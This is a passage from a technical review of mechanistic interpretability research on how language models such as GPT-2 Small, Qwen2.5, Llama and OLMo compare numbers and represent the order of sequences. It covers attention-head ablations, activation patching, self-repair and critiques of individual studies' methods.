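No single neuron can make the comparison. A neuron writes a fixed pattern of scores $w_i(z)$ over the possible endings, and the start year only changes how strongly it fires. The MLP's total score for an ending is

$$s(z \mid y) = \sum_i a_i(y)\, w_i(z)$$

where $a_i(y)$ is the activation of neuron $i$. Suppose one neuron fires for start years from 30 on and favours endings above 30, and another does the same at 60. For a start year of 40, only the first fires. For 70, both fire, and endings above 60 get the highest score. With only two neurons the cutoff is crude (31 still gets a boost when the start year is 40), but more neurons would sharpen it. In MLP 10, the ten most important of 3,072 neurons already add up to a rough version of "greater than".

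Head 9.1, GPT-2 Small's successor head, is also part of this circuit and is the only head among the strongest direct contributors to the output. Successor heads tend to favour larger numbers, so 9.1 may do some of the comparing itself.

Some later papers attribute more of the comparison to attention heads. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) calls 9.1 a comparison head, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that the task is concentrated in two heads in GPT-2 Small but spread over five heads and the late MLPs in Pythia-160M. *Beyond Patching* looks for components specific to one kind of task, so it may miss MLPs that serve many tasks. Hanna and colleagues patched the MLPs, which gives more direct evidence of what GPT-2 Small relies on.

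Other models may well compare years differently. *What Survives Distillation?* reports that DistilGPT-2 keeps 87.7% of the performance with only six layers. It must therefore compare years without any layers as deep as layers 8 to 11. Three models that Xu tested, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, solve the task almost perfectly.

In GPT-2 Small, MLPs 0 to 3 and the early heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 process the "32" at its own position before later heads pick it up. The normal and corrupted prompts are identical up to that token, so any difference in what these heads write there must come from the token itself. The simplest explanation is that the heads help the model read the token, which may also be why head 0.1 matters for continuing sequences.

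### A comparison or a lookup table?

Hanna and colleagues plotted the vectors that reach the MLPs along their two main directions of variation. The start years lay in order along a curve, and much of this structure was already present in the token embeddings. This ordering alone does not show that the MLPs use the curve to compare years.

The researchers tested this but write that their experiments "struggle to prove this causally". Removing the directions they had plotted hardly changed the model's performance. Erasing all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' output lowered the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The MLPs may read the year nonlinearly, or the model may have a second route for this information.

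The circuit works on prompts that aren't about wars or dates. It recovers 88.9% of the model's performance on prompts about a price that ranges from "$1732 to $17". But GPT-2 Small also uses the circuit on some prompts where it leads to the wrong answer. For example, the model completes "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" with a later year. It makes the same mistake with years BC. For "1732 is smaller than 17", the model repeats "32" and uses other components.

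Hanna and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small on unordered lists of random four-digit numbers from the same century. After a short list, the model usually predicted a number larger than the last one. Only when lists reached about 20 numbers did it predict larger and smaller numbers equally often. The greater-than circuit was responsible for this preference too. Since the circuit can favor a larger number even when the list isn't ascending, it is unlikely to be a detector of order.

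They place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general arithmetic. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, adds some evidence for memorisation. Goodfire trained a network to imitate GPT-2 Small's MLPs using features that are mostly inactive, then studied which features mattered when the model predicted the end year of a war that began in 1711. One was active only when the last two digits of the start year were between 06 and 14, and it promoted endings from about 10 to 30. Another was active only for 11, like an entry in a table. Others promoted large endings regardless of the start year.

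These features came from a single prompt, so it isn't surprising that several centre on 11. This kind of training also tends to break a smooth computation into narrow pieces. The results are compatible with a lookup table, but they don't show that the original MLPs contain one.

### How Qwen2.5 puts two numbers on a plane

Hindupur and colleagues learned more about the geometry in a more recent model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave the model one solved example and then asked for the maximum of two numbers. It answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. Because the model processes numbers digit by digit, the researchers studied its representation of each number at the last digit.

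By the end of layer 13 (of 28), the vectors for the first number lie on a curve, but the model can compare the numbers using the vectors' positions along a single direction, $u$. The researchers found $u$ with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying only the component along it from one run into another changes the answer as intended. On held-out pairs, copying along $u$ worked 94% of the time.

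In layer 14, head 14.14 attends from the second number to the first, whatever its value. It writes the first number's size along a new direction, $v_1$. The second number's size is already in the residual stream along $v_2$, so the two simply add:

$$x = f_1(y_1)\, v_1 + f_2(y_2)\, v_2$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two numbers, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ increase with them, but not linearly. The two directions are nearly perpendicular (their cosine similarity is −0.08), so the model can represent the numbers separately. Each pair becomes a point on a plane, and a straight line separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is larger.

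Suppose $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both base-10 logarithms. Then the pair (60, 10) lies at (1.78, 1), and (3, 10) lies at (0.48, 1). The dividing line is where the two coordinates are equal, so these pairs are on opposite sides of it.

### Why the patched model answers 3

Copying the relevant activations from a run on (60, 10) into a run on (3, 10), where the right answer is 10, makes the model answer 3 rather than 60.

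The patch moves the point from (0.48, 1) to (1.78, 1), so the model treats the first number as the larger. But the model uses the plane only to decide which position in the prompt holds the maximum. It then copies the number at that position, which is still 3.

A cruder patch shows this copying. Hindupur and colleagues ran the model on (55, 33) and replaced the whole vector at the last digit of the second number with the one from (55, 70). The model answered 30, copying the 3 from the unpatched first digit and the 0 from the patched last digit. Such patches produced the intended first digit in 98% of cases but the intended whole number in only 11.5%.

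The next table shows how often narrower patches at the second number's position gave the intended first digit. The columns separate pairs of runs that differ in the first number from pairs that differ in the second.

| What the researchers copied | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1$, in the output of head 14.14 | 46% | 0% |
| $v_2$ | 0% | 79% |
| The whole plane | 81% | 95% |

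Head 14.14 stands out in layer 14, but other heads in that layer or an earlier one probably supply some of the same information. Copying along $v_1$ in the residual stream, after every head in layer 14 had written to it, raised the success rate from 46% to 71%.

### From local comparisons to a single answer

The plane makes the answer available, but turning it into a yes or no takes a nonlinear step. Each neuron in Qwen's MLPs takes two linear readings of the residual stream and multiplies them, after passing one through a function that acts as a gate:

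$$n(x) = \mathrm{swish}(g\cdot x)\,(r\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When $g\cdot x$ is well below zero, the gate is nearly closed and the neuron outputs almost nothing. Suppose the gate opens only when the second number is above 50, and $r\cdot x$ measures how far the second number exceeds the first. The neuron then compares the two numbers only when the second is above 50. Its output is positive for (40, 70), negative for (90, 70), and almost zero for (10, 20).

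Hindupur and colleagues found neurons of roughly this kind in layer 14. Neuron 9459 responds when the second number is larger, but only within a limited region, while neuron 6150 mainly picks out a range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results, responding positively across the whole range when the second number is larger and negatively when the first is. Together they write the answer along a single direction.

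The researchers estimated how much each of the 37,888 neurons in the two MLPs contributed. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, ranked in the top 20 both when the first number differed and when the second did. Holding these twelve at their original values made patches on the plane much less effective. This links the plane to specific neurons that use it, which Hanna and colleagues couldn't do in GPT-2 Small.

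### The largest number so far

To compare three numbers, Qwen2.5 uses much of the same mechanism. At the third number, head 14.14 brings in the first number and head 14.18 brings in the second, so the sum has three terms. The MLPs then set a flag indicating whether the current number is the largest so far. They set a similar flag at the second number.

| List | Flag at second number | Flag at third number | Maximum |
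|---|---|---|---|
| 20 50 70 | Yes | Yes | Third |
| 20 70 50 | Yes | No | Second |
| 70 20 50 | No | No | First |

The maximum is always at the latest "yes", or at the first number if there is none. At the end of the prompt, head 20.27 attends to the largest number. The researchers suspect that the model finds it by looking for the latest "yes", but they leave that step to future work. The evidence is weaker than for pairs because patches rarely changed the answer, so the researchers had to rely on shifts in the logits.

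These flags could also show whether a list is in ascending order, which is true exactly when every number is the largest so far. In "8 1 4", neither flag is on. Nobody has tested whether Qwen2.5 uses the flags this way when it continues a sequence. If it does, the check would happen in layers 14 and 15, well above the sequence-member detection heads in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2-7B.

### What the Qwen2.5 account leaves open

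Hindupur and colleagues claim that their directions are sufficient to change the answer. They don't claim the directions are necessary, because the model may be able to compare numbers in other ways without them. They also note that distributed alignment search can find shortcuts. When they trained a direction on only 16 examples, it worked on all of them but on 69% of new ones, so they used 128 instead. The neurons and heads they found make a shortcut less likely, but the study covers one model and one operation.

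The patching experiments are also limited to pairs whose first digits differ, so the first digits alone determine which number is larger. The experiments therefore can't show how the model compares numbers like 43 and 47.

In hard cases, models can hold accurate information about the size of numbers and still compare them badly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, a probe could accurately read the size of numbers from the models' vectors, but the models were right only 50 to 70% of the time when asked which of two numbers was larger and one was in scientific notation, as in $5.7\times10^2$ and 580.

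Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied a similar failure with units. To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, a model could convert both to metres and take the difference of their logarithms:

$$\log_{10} 110 - \log_{10} 1.2 + \log_{10} 0.01 - \log_{10} 1 \approx -0.04$$

The result is just below zero, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. In all seven models tested, accuracy was high when this margin was large and dropped sharply when it was near zero.

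The errors suggest that the models don't convert units exactly. When two metric lengths were nearly equal, the true difference between them explained only 2% of the variance in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. These cues conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, so a model that relies on them has little basis for choosing. Sasaki and colleagues could also shift the model's answers by changing activations along directions aligned with the differences in number and unit, so the cues affect its answers and don't merely correlate with them.

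### "Is X larger than Y?" in six models

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, looked for the same circuit in six models. They used prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and swapped the two numbers to create the corrupted versions. All six models answered correctly at least 98% of the time. The table shows the head whose clean output, patched in at the last token, restored the largest share of the logit difference.

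| Model | Layers | Top head | Restored | Next-best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24.5 | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17.1 | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22.5 | 33% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18.15 | 22% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 15.4 | 23% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 42 | 25.8 | 8% | 7% |

In the Qwen models, the two main directions of variation in the residual stream separate "yes" prompts from "no" prompts just after the top head's layer, but not just before it. Bhardia and colleagues infer that the heads themselves create the "greater than" signal. In Llama and Gemma, the separation appears before the top head runs, and the researchers conclude that these models spread the comparison over many components.

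The Qwen result has another possible explanation. When a signal first appears at the last token, a head may have just copied it from an earlier one. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hindupur and colleagues found the finished comparison at the second number by layer 15. Head 18.15 runs three layers later, so it could be carrying the result to the end of the prompt. The two studies used different prompts, so this isn't certain. Patching activations at the second number's last digit between layers 15 and 18 on the "Is X > Y?" prompts would help settle it.

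The contrast between model families is also less clear than the paper suggests. Llama's top head restores more than twice as much as its next-best head, a wider gap than in any of the Qwen models. Yet the paper describes the top heads in both Llama and Gemma as not sharply distinct from the others, which is true only of Gemma. The main evidence for a different mechanism in Llama is how early the signal appears.

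### Can eight heads repair the 9.11 error?

Many language models have judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.8. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made this mistake in a question-and-answer format but not in a plainer one. Copying the attention of layer 10 (of 32) from a run in the plainer format corrected the error. According to the paper, any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads are enough, seven are never enough, and odd-numbered heads don't work.

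If this were right, heads in the first third of the model's layers would compare the size of numbers. There is good reason to doubt it, because a head's own number doesn't affect what the model computes, and neighbouring heads could swap numbers without changing any output. Training therefore has no obvious way to treat even-numbered and odd-numbered heads differently. An error in the code seems more likely, such as the one Huang found in a program that ablated the wrong part of an attention layer.

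The statistics are also much weaker than they look. The paper reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but the model always chose its most likely token and the random seed was fixed, so the trials repeat one experiment. Sandoval tried five pairs of decimals, but only two produced the error, and the repair worked on one of those two.

The scale of the search is implausible too. Sandoval reports testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each, or about 6.5 million runs. Finishing them in the reported four to five hours on one graphics processor, one prompt at a time, would require more than 360 runs a second from a model with eight billion parameters.

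The paper also contradicts itself. It says in one place that the repair needs all 32 heads and in another that eight are enough, and an appendix lists the question-and-answer format as the one that works. Even a sound version of the experiment would show only that attention in layer 10 affects the answer. The heads might carry information about the prompt's format, while later MLPs compare the numbers.

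### How far up the model the comparison happens

The two detailed accounts agree fairly well that heads mostly bring the numbers together and MLPs compare them. The comparison happens in layers 8 to 11 of 12 in GPT-2 Small and layers 14 and 15 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at or beyond the middle of both models. The signal that Bhardia and colleagues found appears slightly earlier, by layer 13 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and partly by layer 18 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They didn't identify the components that produce it.

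Early heads that respond to sequences are unlikely to depend on these comparisons. Head 4.4 in GPT-2 Small runs four layers before MLP 8, so it can't use the output of MLPs 8 to 11. If it matches each number to its predecessor, as its counterpart in DistilGPT-2 does, it can do so without computing which of the two is larger.

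## Whether order depends on particular heads

Ablating head 4.4 in GPT-2 Small, or head 5.25 in the pruned circuits of Llama-2-7B, worsens sequence continuation. This doesn't settle whether order depends on those heads, because the intact model may get the same information from other heads.

If a few heads represent order, removing them should stop the model from continuing sequences, while removing the same number of other heads should have little effect. If order is spread across many heads, the model should still continue sequences after any small set is removed and fail only when many are. Llama-2-7B partly fits both descriptions.

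### Removing 80 to 90 heads

Lan and colleagues pruned Llama-2-7B for numerals, number words and months, which left sets of 80 to 90 of its 1,024 heads. The numerals set has 86, and all three sets share 16. They zeroed each set in the full model and tested the model on 50 prompts of each type, then did the same with random sets of 100 heads. The table shows the share of prompts that the model got wrong.

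| Prompts | Numerals heads | Number-word heads | Months heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up by 1 | 96% | 100% | 98% | 3% |
| By 2 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| By 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| By 10 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| By 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Two-digit addition | 98% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 96% | 92% | 94% | 20% |
| One-digit addition | 62% | 46% | 92% | 16% |
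| One-digit subtraction | 72% | 46% | 74% | 12% |

The gap for counting up by 1 is far too large to be due to chance. The sets of heads are also interchangeable, since the model fails on 98% of numeral sequences without the heads identified using months.

The three sets of heads aren't specific to order, though. Removing any one of them breaks almost all two-digit additions, which involve no ordered list. Some of these heads probably read numbers or help write them, which both tasks require.

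The control is also weaker than it could be, because the random heads came from anywhere in the model. If the sequence heads are concentrated in layers where removing any head does a lot of damage, part of the gap comes from their location. But the random sets could also include sequence heads outside the shared 16, about seven from the numerals set on average, which makes the measured gap slightly too small.

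When prompted to list the months of the year, Llama-2-7B without its months heads still wrote a numbered list of months, but it repeated February and jumped from May to August. Without the numerals heads it stopped at June, and without the number-word heads it stopped at February. With 86 randomly chosen heads removed, it kept the months in order in 47 of 50 draws. The months heads therefore seem to matter for order in particular, at least on this prompt.

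### How many heads "1 2 3" can lose

A set of 86 heads is large, at 8% of the model's heads. Removing smaller sets hurts the model's performance on simple sequences much less. Lan and colleagues estimate that 40 to 80 heads must be removed before the model fails on most prompts like "1 2 3". Removing only the three most important heads doesn't cause that much failure, although it made the model fail on more than a third of their word problems about months.

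They suggest that the large sets contain backup circuits. That is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that many heads each contribute a little to the answer. Suppose the logit of "4" is 6 above the next-highest logit, and each of 60 heads adds 0.1 to this lead. The model keeps answering "4" until nearly all 60 are removed, even though none of them is a backup for another. "1 2 3" is also such a common string that the model may be able to continue it from memory.

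If many heads each contribute a little, the logit difference should fall steadily as researchers remove more of them. If backup heads take over for the removed ones, it should stay nearly flat and then collapse. The published figures cover only right and wrong answers, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

Redundancy also varies between sequences of the same kind. In Spanish, removing either head 16.0 or head 20.17 was enough to stop the model from continuing "uno dos tres", but it failed on "seis siete ocho" only when the researchers removed a whole set of heads. For "enero, febrero, marzo", removing the 16 shared heads was enough. These are single prompts in a language that the model handles less well, so the correct answer's lead over the next-best one may have been small before any heads were removed.

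Removing heads separately and then together is more informative. The next table shows the drop in performance for two heads under three idealised arrangements.

| Arrangement | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Each contributes half | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Both are necessary | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If removing several heads together lowers performance by more than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, the heads can compensate for each other. If the combined drop is smaller than that sum, the heads probably form a chain in which one uses another's output, or at least write some of the same information.

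*The Communication Map of a Transformer* compares the effects of ablating five induction heads, the rest of their group, and the whole group. Induction heads attend to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token. In the four models where the five heads matter by themselves, the drops from ablating the two parts separately add up to well over the drop from ablating the whole group. This looks more like heads working in a chain than heads backing each other up, although once one ablation has removed most of the behaviour, the other can't reduce it much further.

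Quirke's figures allow a similar check for questions about a number's properties, such as whether it is odd or prime. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the five most selective heads one at a time worsened performance by a total of 0.63 nats, and removing them together worsened it by 0.55. So these five heads don't compensate for one another when removed, though other heads might compensate for them.

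Nobody has published this comparison for heads that respond to ordered lists. The nearest result comes from month questions in Llama-2-7B. The model's correct answers stayed correct when any one of heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17 was removed, but many became wrong when all three were removed. This is consistent with the heads backing each other up, but those questions contain no list. Sandoval's claim that any eight of 16 heads can repair a comparison would be an even clearer example of backup heads if the experiment were reliable.

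### Self-repair

Backup heads can be inactive in the intact model. Researchers mapping GPT-2 Small's circuit for the John-and-Mary sentences found heads that copied the right name mainly after the usual heads were removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar in Google DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model.

Researchers compared two measures of a component's importance. Its direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's logit. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers remove the component and let later components respond. On 1,209 prompts about facts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect it to be at least as large because later components lose an input.

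In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made the heads in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Some later MLPs normally lower the leading answer's score, and they lowered it less after the ablation had weakened that answer. In the middle layers, these responses together offset about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

Researchers first saw backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Chinchilla shows similar backup behavior and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

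Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work to single heads and ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found such repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

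Part of this repair comes from rescaling and involves no other head. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else ends up slightly larger. If the right answer has a logit of 15, a 2% increase adds 0.3. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. They also warn that zero ablation, which Lan and colleagues used on Llama-2-7B, changes the stream's size the most.

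A small drop after ablation is evidence of a backup head only if another head takes over. The drop can also be small because an MLP suppresses the answer less or because of rescaling.

Even a real backup head may not back up the detection of order. If GPT-2 Small loses successor head 9.1, another component could still produce "4" by counting up from the latest number, but the model might have only one way to detect that the list is in order.

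Self-repair research reveals little about that earlier step. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so later components had little direct effect to replace. If head 4.4 has a backup, that backup is probably another head that relates the numbers to each other, and measurements at the output won't identify it.

Some heads may have no backups. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that models don't seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token heads or induction heads. They suggest that these functions are too basic to depend on whichever head is available.

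### Counting and comparing in three other models

Xu's June 2026 study is the broadest test of whether the same kinds of head matter in different models. It covers Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only eight of the 64 MLPs in a layer.

For the sequence task, Xu used 118 lists of days, months, ordinals and numbers, and the models continued 76% to 81% of them correctly. Xu looked for successor heads by picking the five heads that attended most strongly from the last item to itself, relative to other positions. For the greater-than task, with prompts about when a war ended, Xu picked the five heads that attended most selectively from the end of the prompt to the start year.

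Xu replaced the chosen heads' outputs with averages, then did the same for ten random draws of heads from the same layers as a comparison. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the standard deviation across draws unless it is close to zero.

| Task | Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | Five supposed successor heads | −38 | −81 | −2 |
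| Sequences | Five random heads | −21 ± 30 | −58 ± 18 | −21 ± 32 |
| Sequences | Previous-token heads | −28 | – | −58 |
| Greater-than | Five heads that attend to the start year | −69 | −1 | −5 |
| Greater-than | Five random heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greater-than | Previous-token heads | 0 | 0 | −6 |

Pythia's greater-than result is the study's best evidence that a few heads can be indispensable. Removing five heads lowers performance by 69 points, while removing random heads from the same layers doesn't lower it at all. But Xu chose these five because they attend to the start year, so they may only carry the year to the end of the prompt, as heads do in GPT-2 Small, where MLPs do most of the comparing.

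In OLMo's greater-than result, the logit difference between valid and invalid years falls by 2.0 from about 5.0, but accuracy hardly changes. OLMo still gives a valid year, with a much smaller margin, so accuracy alone doesn't show the effect of these heads.

The sequence results are harder to interpret. Removing the five supposed successor heads drops OLMo's accuracy from 81% to zero, but removing five random heads also lowers it by 58 points on average. All of these heads are in layer 0. The chosen set does 1.4 times as much damage as the average random set, or 1.3 standard deviations more. This is below Xu's threshold for a primary cause, which is three times the damage, although the paper's summary lists the set as OLMo's main result for the task. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so the true gap may be wider.

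The Pythia results show why one random draw isn't enough. In Xu's first draw, ablating the random heads lowered the score by only 3 points, which would make the chosen heads look 11 times as damaging. Over ten draws, that ratio fell to 1.8. The drops ranged from 0 to 73 points, so at least one random set was far more damaging than the chosen one.

Xu attributes the large effects of random heads to layer 0, but Pythia's random heads come from layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, because they were matched by layer to the five chosen heads. Pythia must have other heads in these layers that matter for sequences, which a search based on attention to the last item missed. Previous-token heads are likely candidates, since removing them lowers performance by 28 points.

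In OLMoE, removing the supposed successor heads lowers performance by 2 points, less than removing random heads does. OLMoE may still have successor heads, because Gould and colleagues define these heads by their output, whereas Xu selected heads by where they attend.

Removing eight previous-token heads lowered OLMoE's accuracy by 58 points. Xu describes the random control for this set as clean, but the table of ten-draw controls doesn't include it. Based on three tasks in this one model, Xu proposes that many abilities of mixture-of-experts models depend on previous-token heads. In a fourth task, completing the John-and-Mary sentences, removing these heads raised accuracy by 26 points.

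Previous-token heads may matter for sequences for a simpler reason. Xu's prompts appear to be bare lists, in which the token before "3" is "2". A previous-token head therefore copies the previous item to each item's position, whatever the two items are, and an MLP could then check whether they are consecutive. OLMoE could detect order this way without a head like 4.4. Putting words between the numbers, as Lan and colleagues did for GPT-2 Small, would stop this from working. If the same eight heads still mattered, they would have to be doing something else.

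The results from the three models make it unlikely that one kind of head is responsible for sequences in every model. Order could still be concentrated in a few heads within a single model. OLMoE's sequence ability seems fairly concentrated, since eight heads are a small part of the model, though they aren't the heads that Xu expected.

### Why layer 0 is hard to test

Every later component depends on layer 0's output. Many heads in this layer attend mainly to the current token, including OLMo's top candidate, which gives 98% of its attention to the last item. Like head 0.1 in GPT-2 Small, these heads probably help the model process each token, so removing them makes it worse at almost everything.

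*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports an extreme case of dependence on individual heads in a toy transformer with four layers of four heads. Once the model had learned its task, zeroing any single head in layer 0 raised the loss by 3.1 to 3.7 nats, which the paper attributes to the heads' role in reading the input. Layer 0 heads already mattered about ten times as much as those in layer 1 when the model was partway through learning the task.

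A matched-random control can't distinguish a head that orders numbers from one that reads tokens if both are essential. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) finds that heads in early and late layers resemble others in their own layer more than middle-layer heads do. A random draw from layer 0 may therefore include heads that function much like the candidates, which makes the comparison harder still. OLMo has only 16 heads per layer, so each draw takes five of the 11 left after excluding the candidates, and two draws share more than two heads on average.

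Quirke compares tasks instead of heads, counting a set of heads as selective only if removing it hurts performance on one type of question much more than on the others. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four of the five heads chosen for questions about the largest or smallest number are in layer 0. This set failed the test because removing it also badly hurt performance on other types of question.

It would also help to replace a head's output with its output on a reordered prompt. Unlike mean ablation, this would remove information about order while keeping information about the token itself. Suppose the prompt is "1 2 3", and researchers replace a layer 0 head's output at the "3" with its output at the "3" in "2 1 3". If the head attends only to the "3", its output is the same in both prompts, so the swap does nothing. If the swap changes the prediction, the head must have used the other numbers.

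### Early heads first, then redundancy

Roy Choudhury combines the two views in a February 2026 preprint. In this account, particular heads are critical for constructing numerical order in the early layers. The residual stream then preserves the order redundantly and carries it to deeper layers, where ablating individual heads does not remove it. The evidence comes from activation patching and head ablation on number sequences. Because the abstract doesn't identify the model or heads and gives no figures, the account is better treated as a hypothesis than as an established result.

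The account is plausible because an early head's output stays in the residual stream unless a later component cancels it. If the ablated heads come after the ones that construct order, we should expect ablation to have little effect, even if the stream contains only one copy of the order information. Saying that order is represented "redundantly" is a stronger claim, because it requires several copies, or several components that can restore a lost one.

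If later layers still represent order after researchers remove the early heads that supposedly construct it, those heads weren't critical. The claims that early heads are critical and that later layers are robust are consistent only if the later layers are robust to the loss of other heads.

Llama-2-7B poorly fits the claim that head 5.25 and a few others are critical for constructing order. Removing those heads should then break simple sequences, yet the model can still continue them after far more heads are removed. It may have many heads that can construct order, or it may not need to represent order to continue a string as familiar as "1 2 3". GPT-2 Small fits the claim better on months and number words than on numerals. Removing head 4.4 from the intact model halves performance on months and number words but reduces it by 13% on numerals.

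In newer models too, later layers don't automatically preserve what earlier layers write. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, OLMo and Qwen2, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If each layer only built on the last, they should point in similar or unrelated directions. When the two contributions are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means the next layer cancels about a fifth of what the previous one wrote. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the effect.

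Numbers are among the tokens corrected most often in this way. In Llama 3.1 8B, tokens such as "10", "12" and "26" averaged more than 11 corrections each, while words such as "learning" and "innovation" averaged fewer than 8. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that correction is common where a token's meaning depends on its context, such as when the token is part of a longer number.

This doesn't show that models erase order, because the measurement covers everything a layer writes, and the later layer could cancel other content while leaving order alone. The cancellation does complicate ablation, because the later layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the earlier layer's output. If researchers remove a head's contribution, its correction may disappear too, making the measured drop smaller than what the head originally wrote.

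### What a stress test of head roles can say about order

The only published evidence for head 4.4 is that the model needs it and that its attention pattern is suggestive. Quirke's stress test requires more, including evidence that a head's output has the expected effect when moved to another prompt.

The most relevant questions in the test ask which of four numbers is the largest, smallest, middle, closest or farthest. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the five selected heads worsened performance by 0.61 nats on these questions and by at most 0.10 on other types. Two of the five, 6.4 and 8.11, are in the first third of the model's 32 layers. Restoring either one while the model processed the prompt reversed nearly all the damage from removing it. The other three mattered mainly while the model was producing its answer.

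Neither early head passed the transfer test. Moving a head's output from a "largest" question to a "smallest" one, or the reverse, changed the log-probability of the other question's answer by −0.02 for head 6.4 and −0.21 for head 8.11. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, moving the output of head 8.1 changed the scores, but control prompts changed them about as much.

These failures are evidence against the heads carrying an instruction such as "pick the largest", but not against them carrying the order of the numbers. The paired questions contain the same four numbers, so a head that encodes their order should produce nearly the same output for both. Moving that output from one prompt to the other would then have almost no effect, which is what happened with head 6.4. A test for order would need two prompts that ask the same question about differently ordered numbers.

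### Two measurements that would separate the views

The competing accounts differ on which components construct the representation of order and on how many copies of it the model keeps. A researcher could test these two questions separately, using ordered and shuffled lists that end in the same number and a probe that distinguishes ordered from shuffled lists in the later layers.

The first measurement replaces the outputs of a few candidate early heads with their outputs on a shuffled list. The second leaves the heads unchanged, removes the probe's direction from the residual stream in a middle layer, and trains a new probe in a later layer. The table shows whether order should still be readable after each intervention.

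| Account | After replacing a few early heads | After removing one direction later |
|---|---|---|
| A few heads construct order, and the model keeps one copy | No | No |
| Many heads construct order independently | Yes | Probably |
| A few heads construct order, and the model keeps several copies | No | Yes |

Probing every layer would also show where other components compensate for the ablated heads. If order is still readable immediately after those heads, other early heads already supplied it. If it disappears and returns several layers later, components in between have reconstructed it.

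In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), ablating heads that help small language models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words did more damage, on average across layers, than ablating comparison heads. But when the ablated heads were in earlier layers, the difference had disappeared by the final layers, so measuring only the final layers would have missed those heads' special role.

Removing directions instead of whole heads would also make the tests more specific. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) does this for position in the text. It identifies 20 dimensions in which a cluster of heads writes position and deletes only those dimensions from the heads' outputs. This raises the model's loss by 0.0117 nats, compared with 0.0011 for 20 random dimensions and 0.0003 for the same dimensions in layer 1 heads that don't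 write to them. The loss rises most for tokens inside numbers, by 0.028 nats. Deleting the directions that separate ordered from shuffled lists could similarly remove order from head 4.4 while leaving the rest of its output in place.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so both measurements need to be checked against the model's behaviour. If order disappears from the later layers but GPT-2 Small still predicts "6" after "2 3 4 5", the model is continuing the list without using the order that the probe detects.
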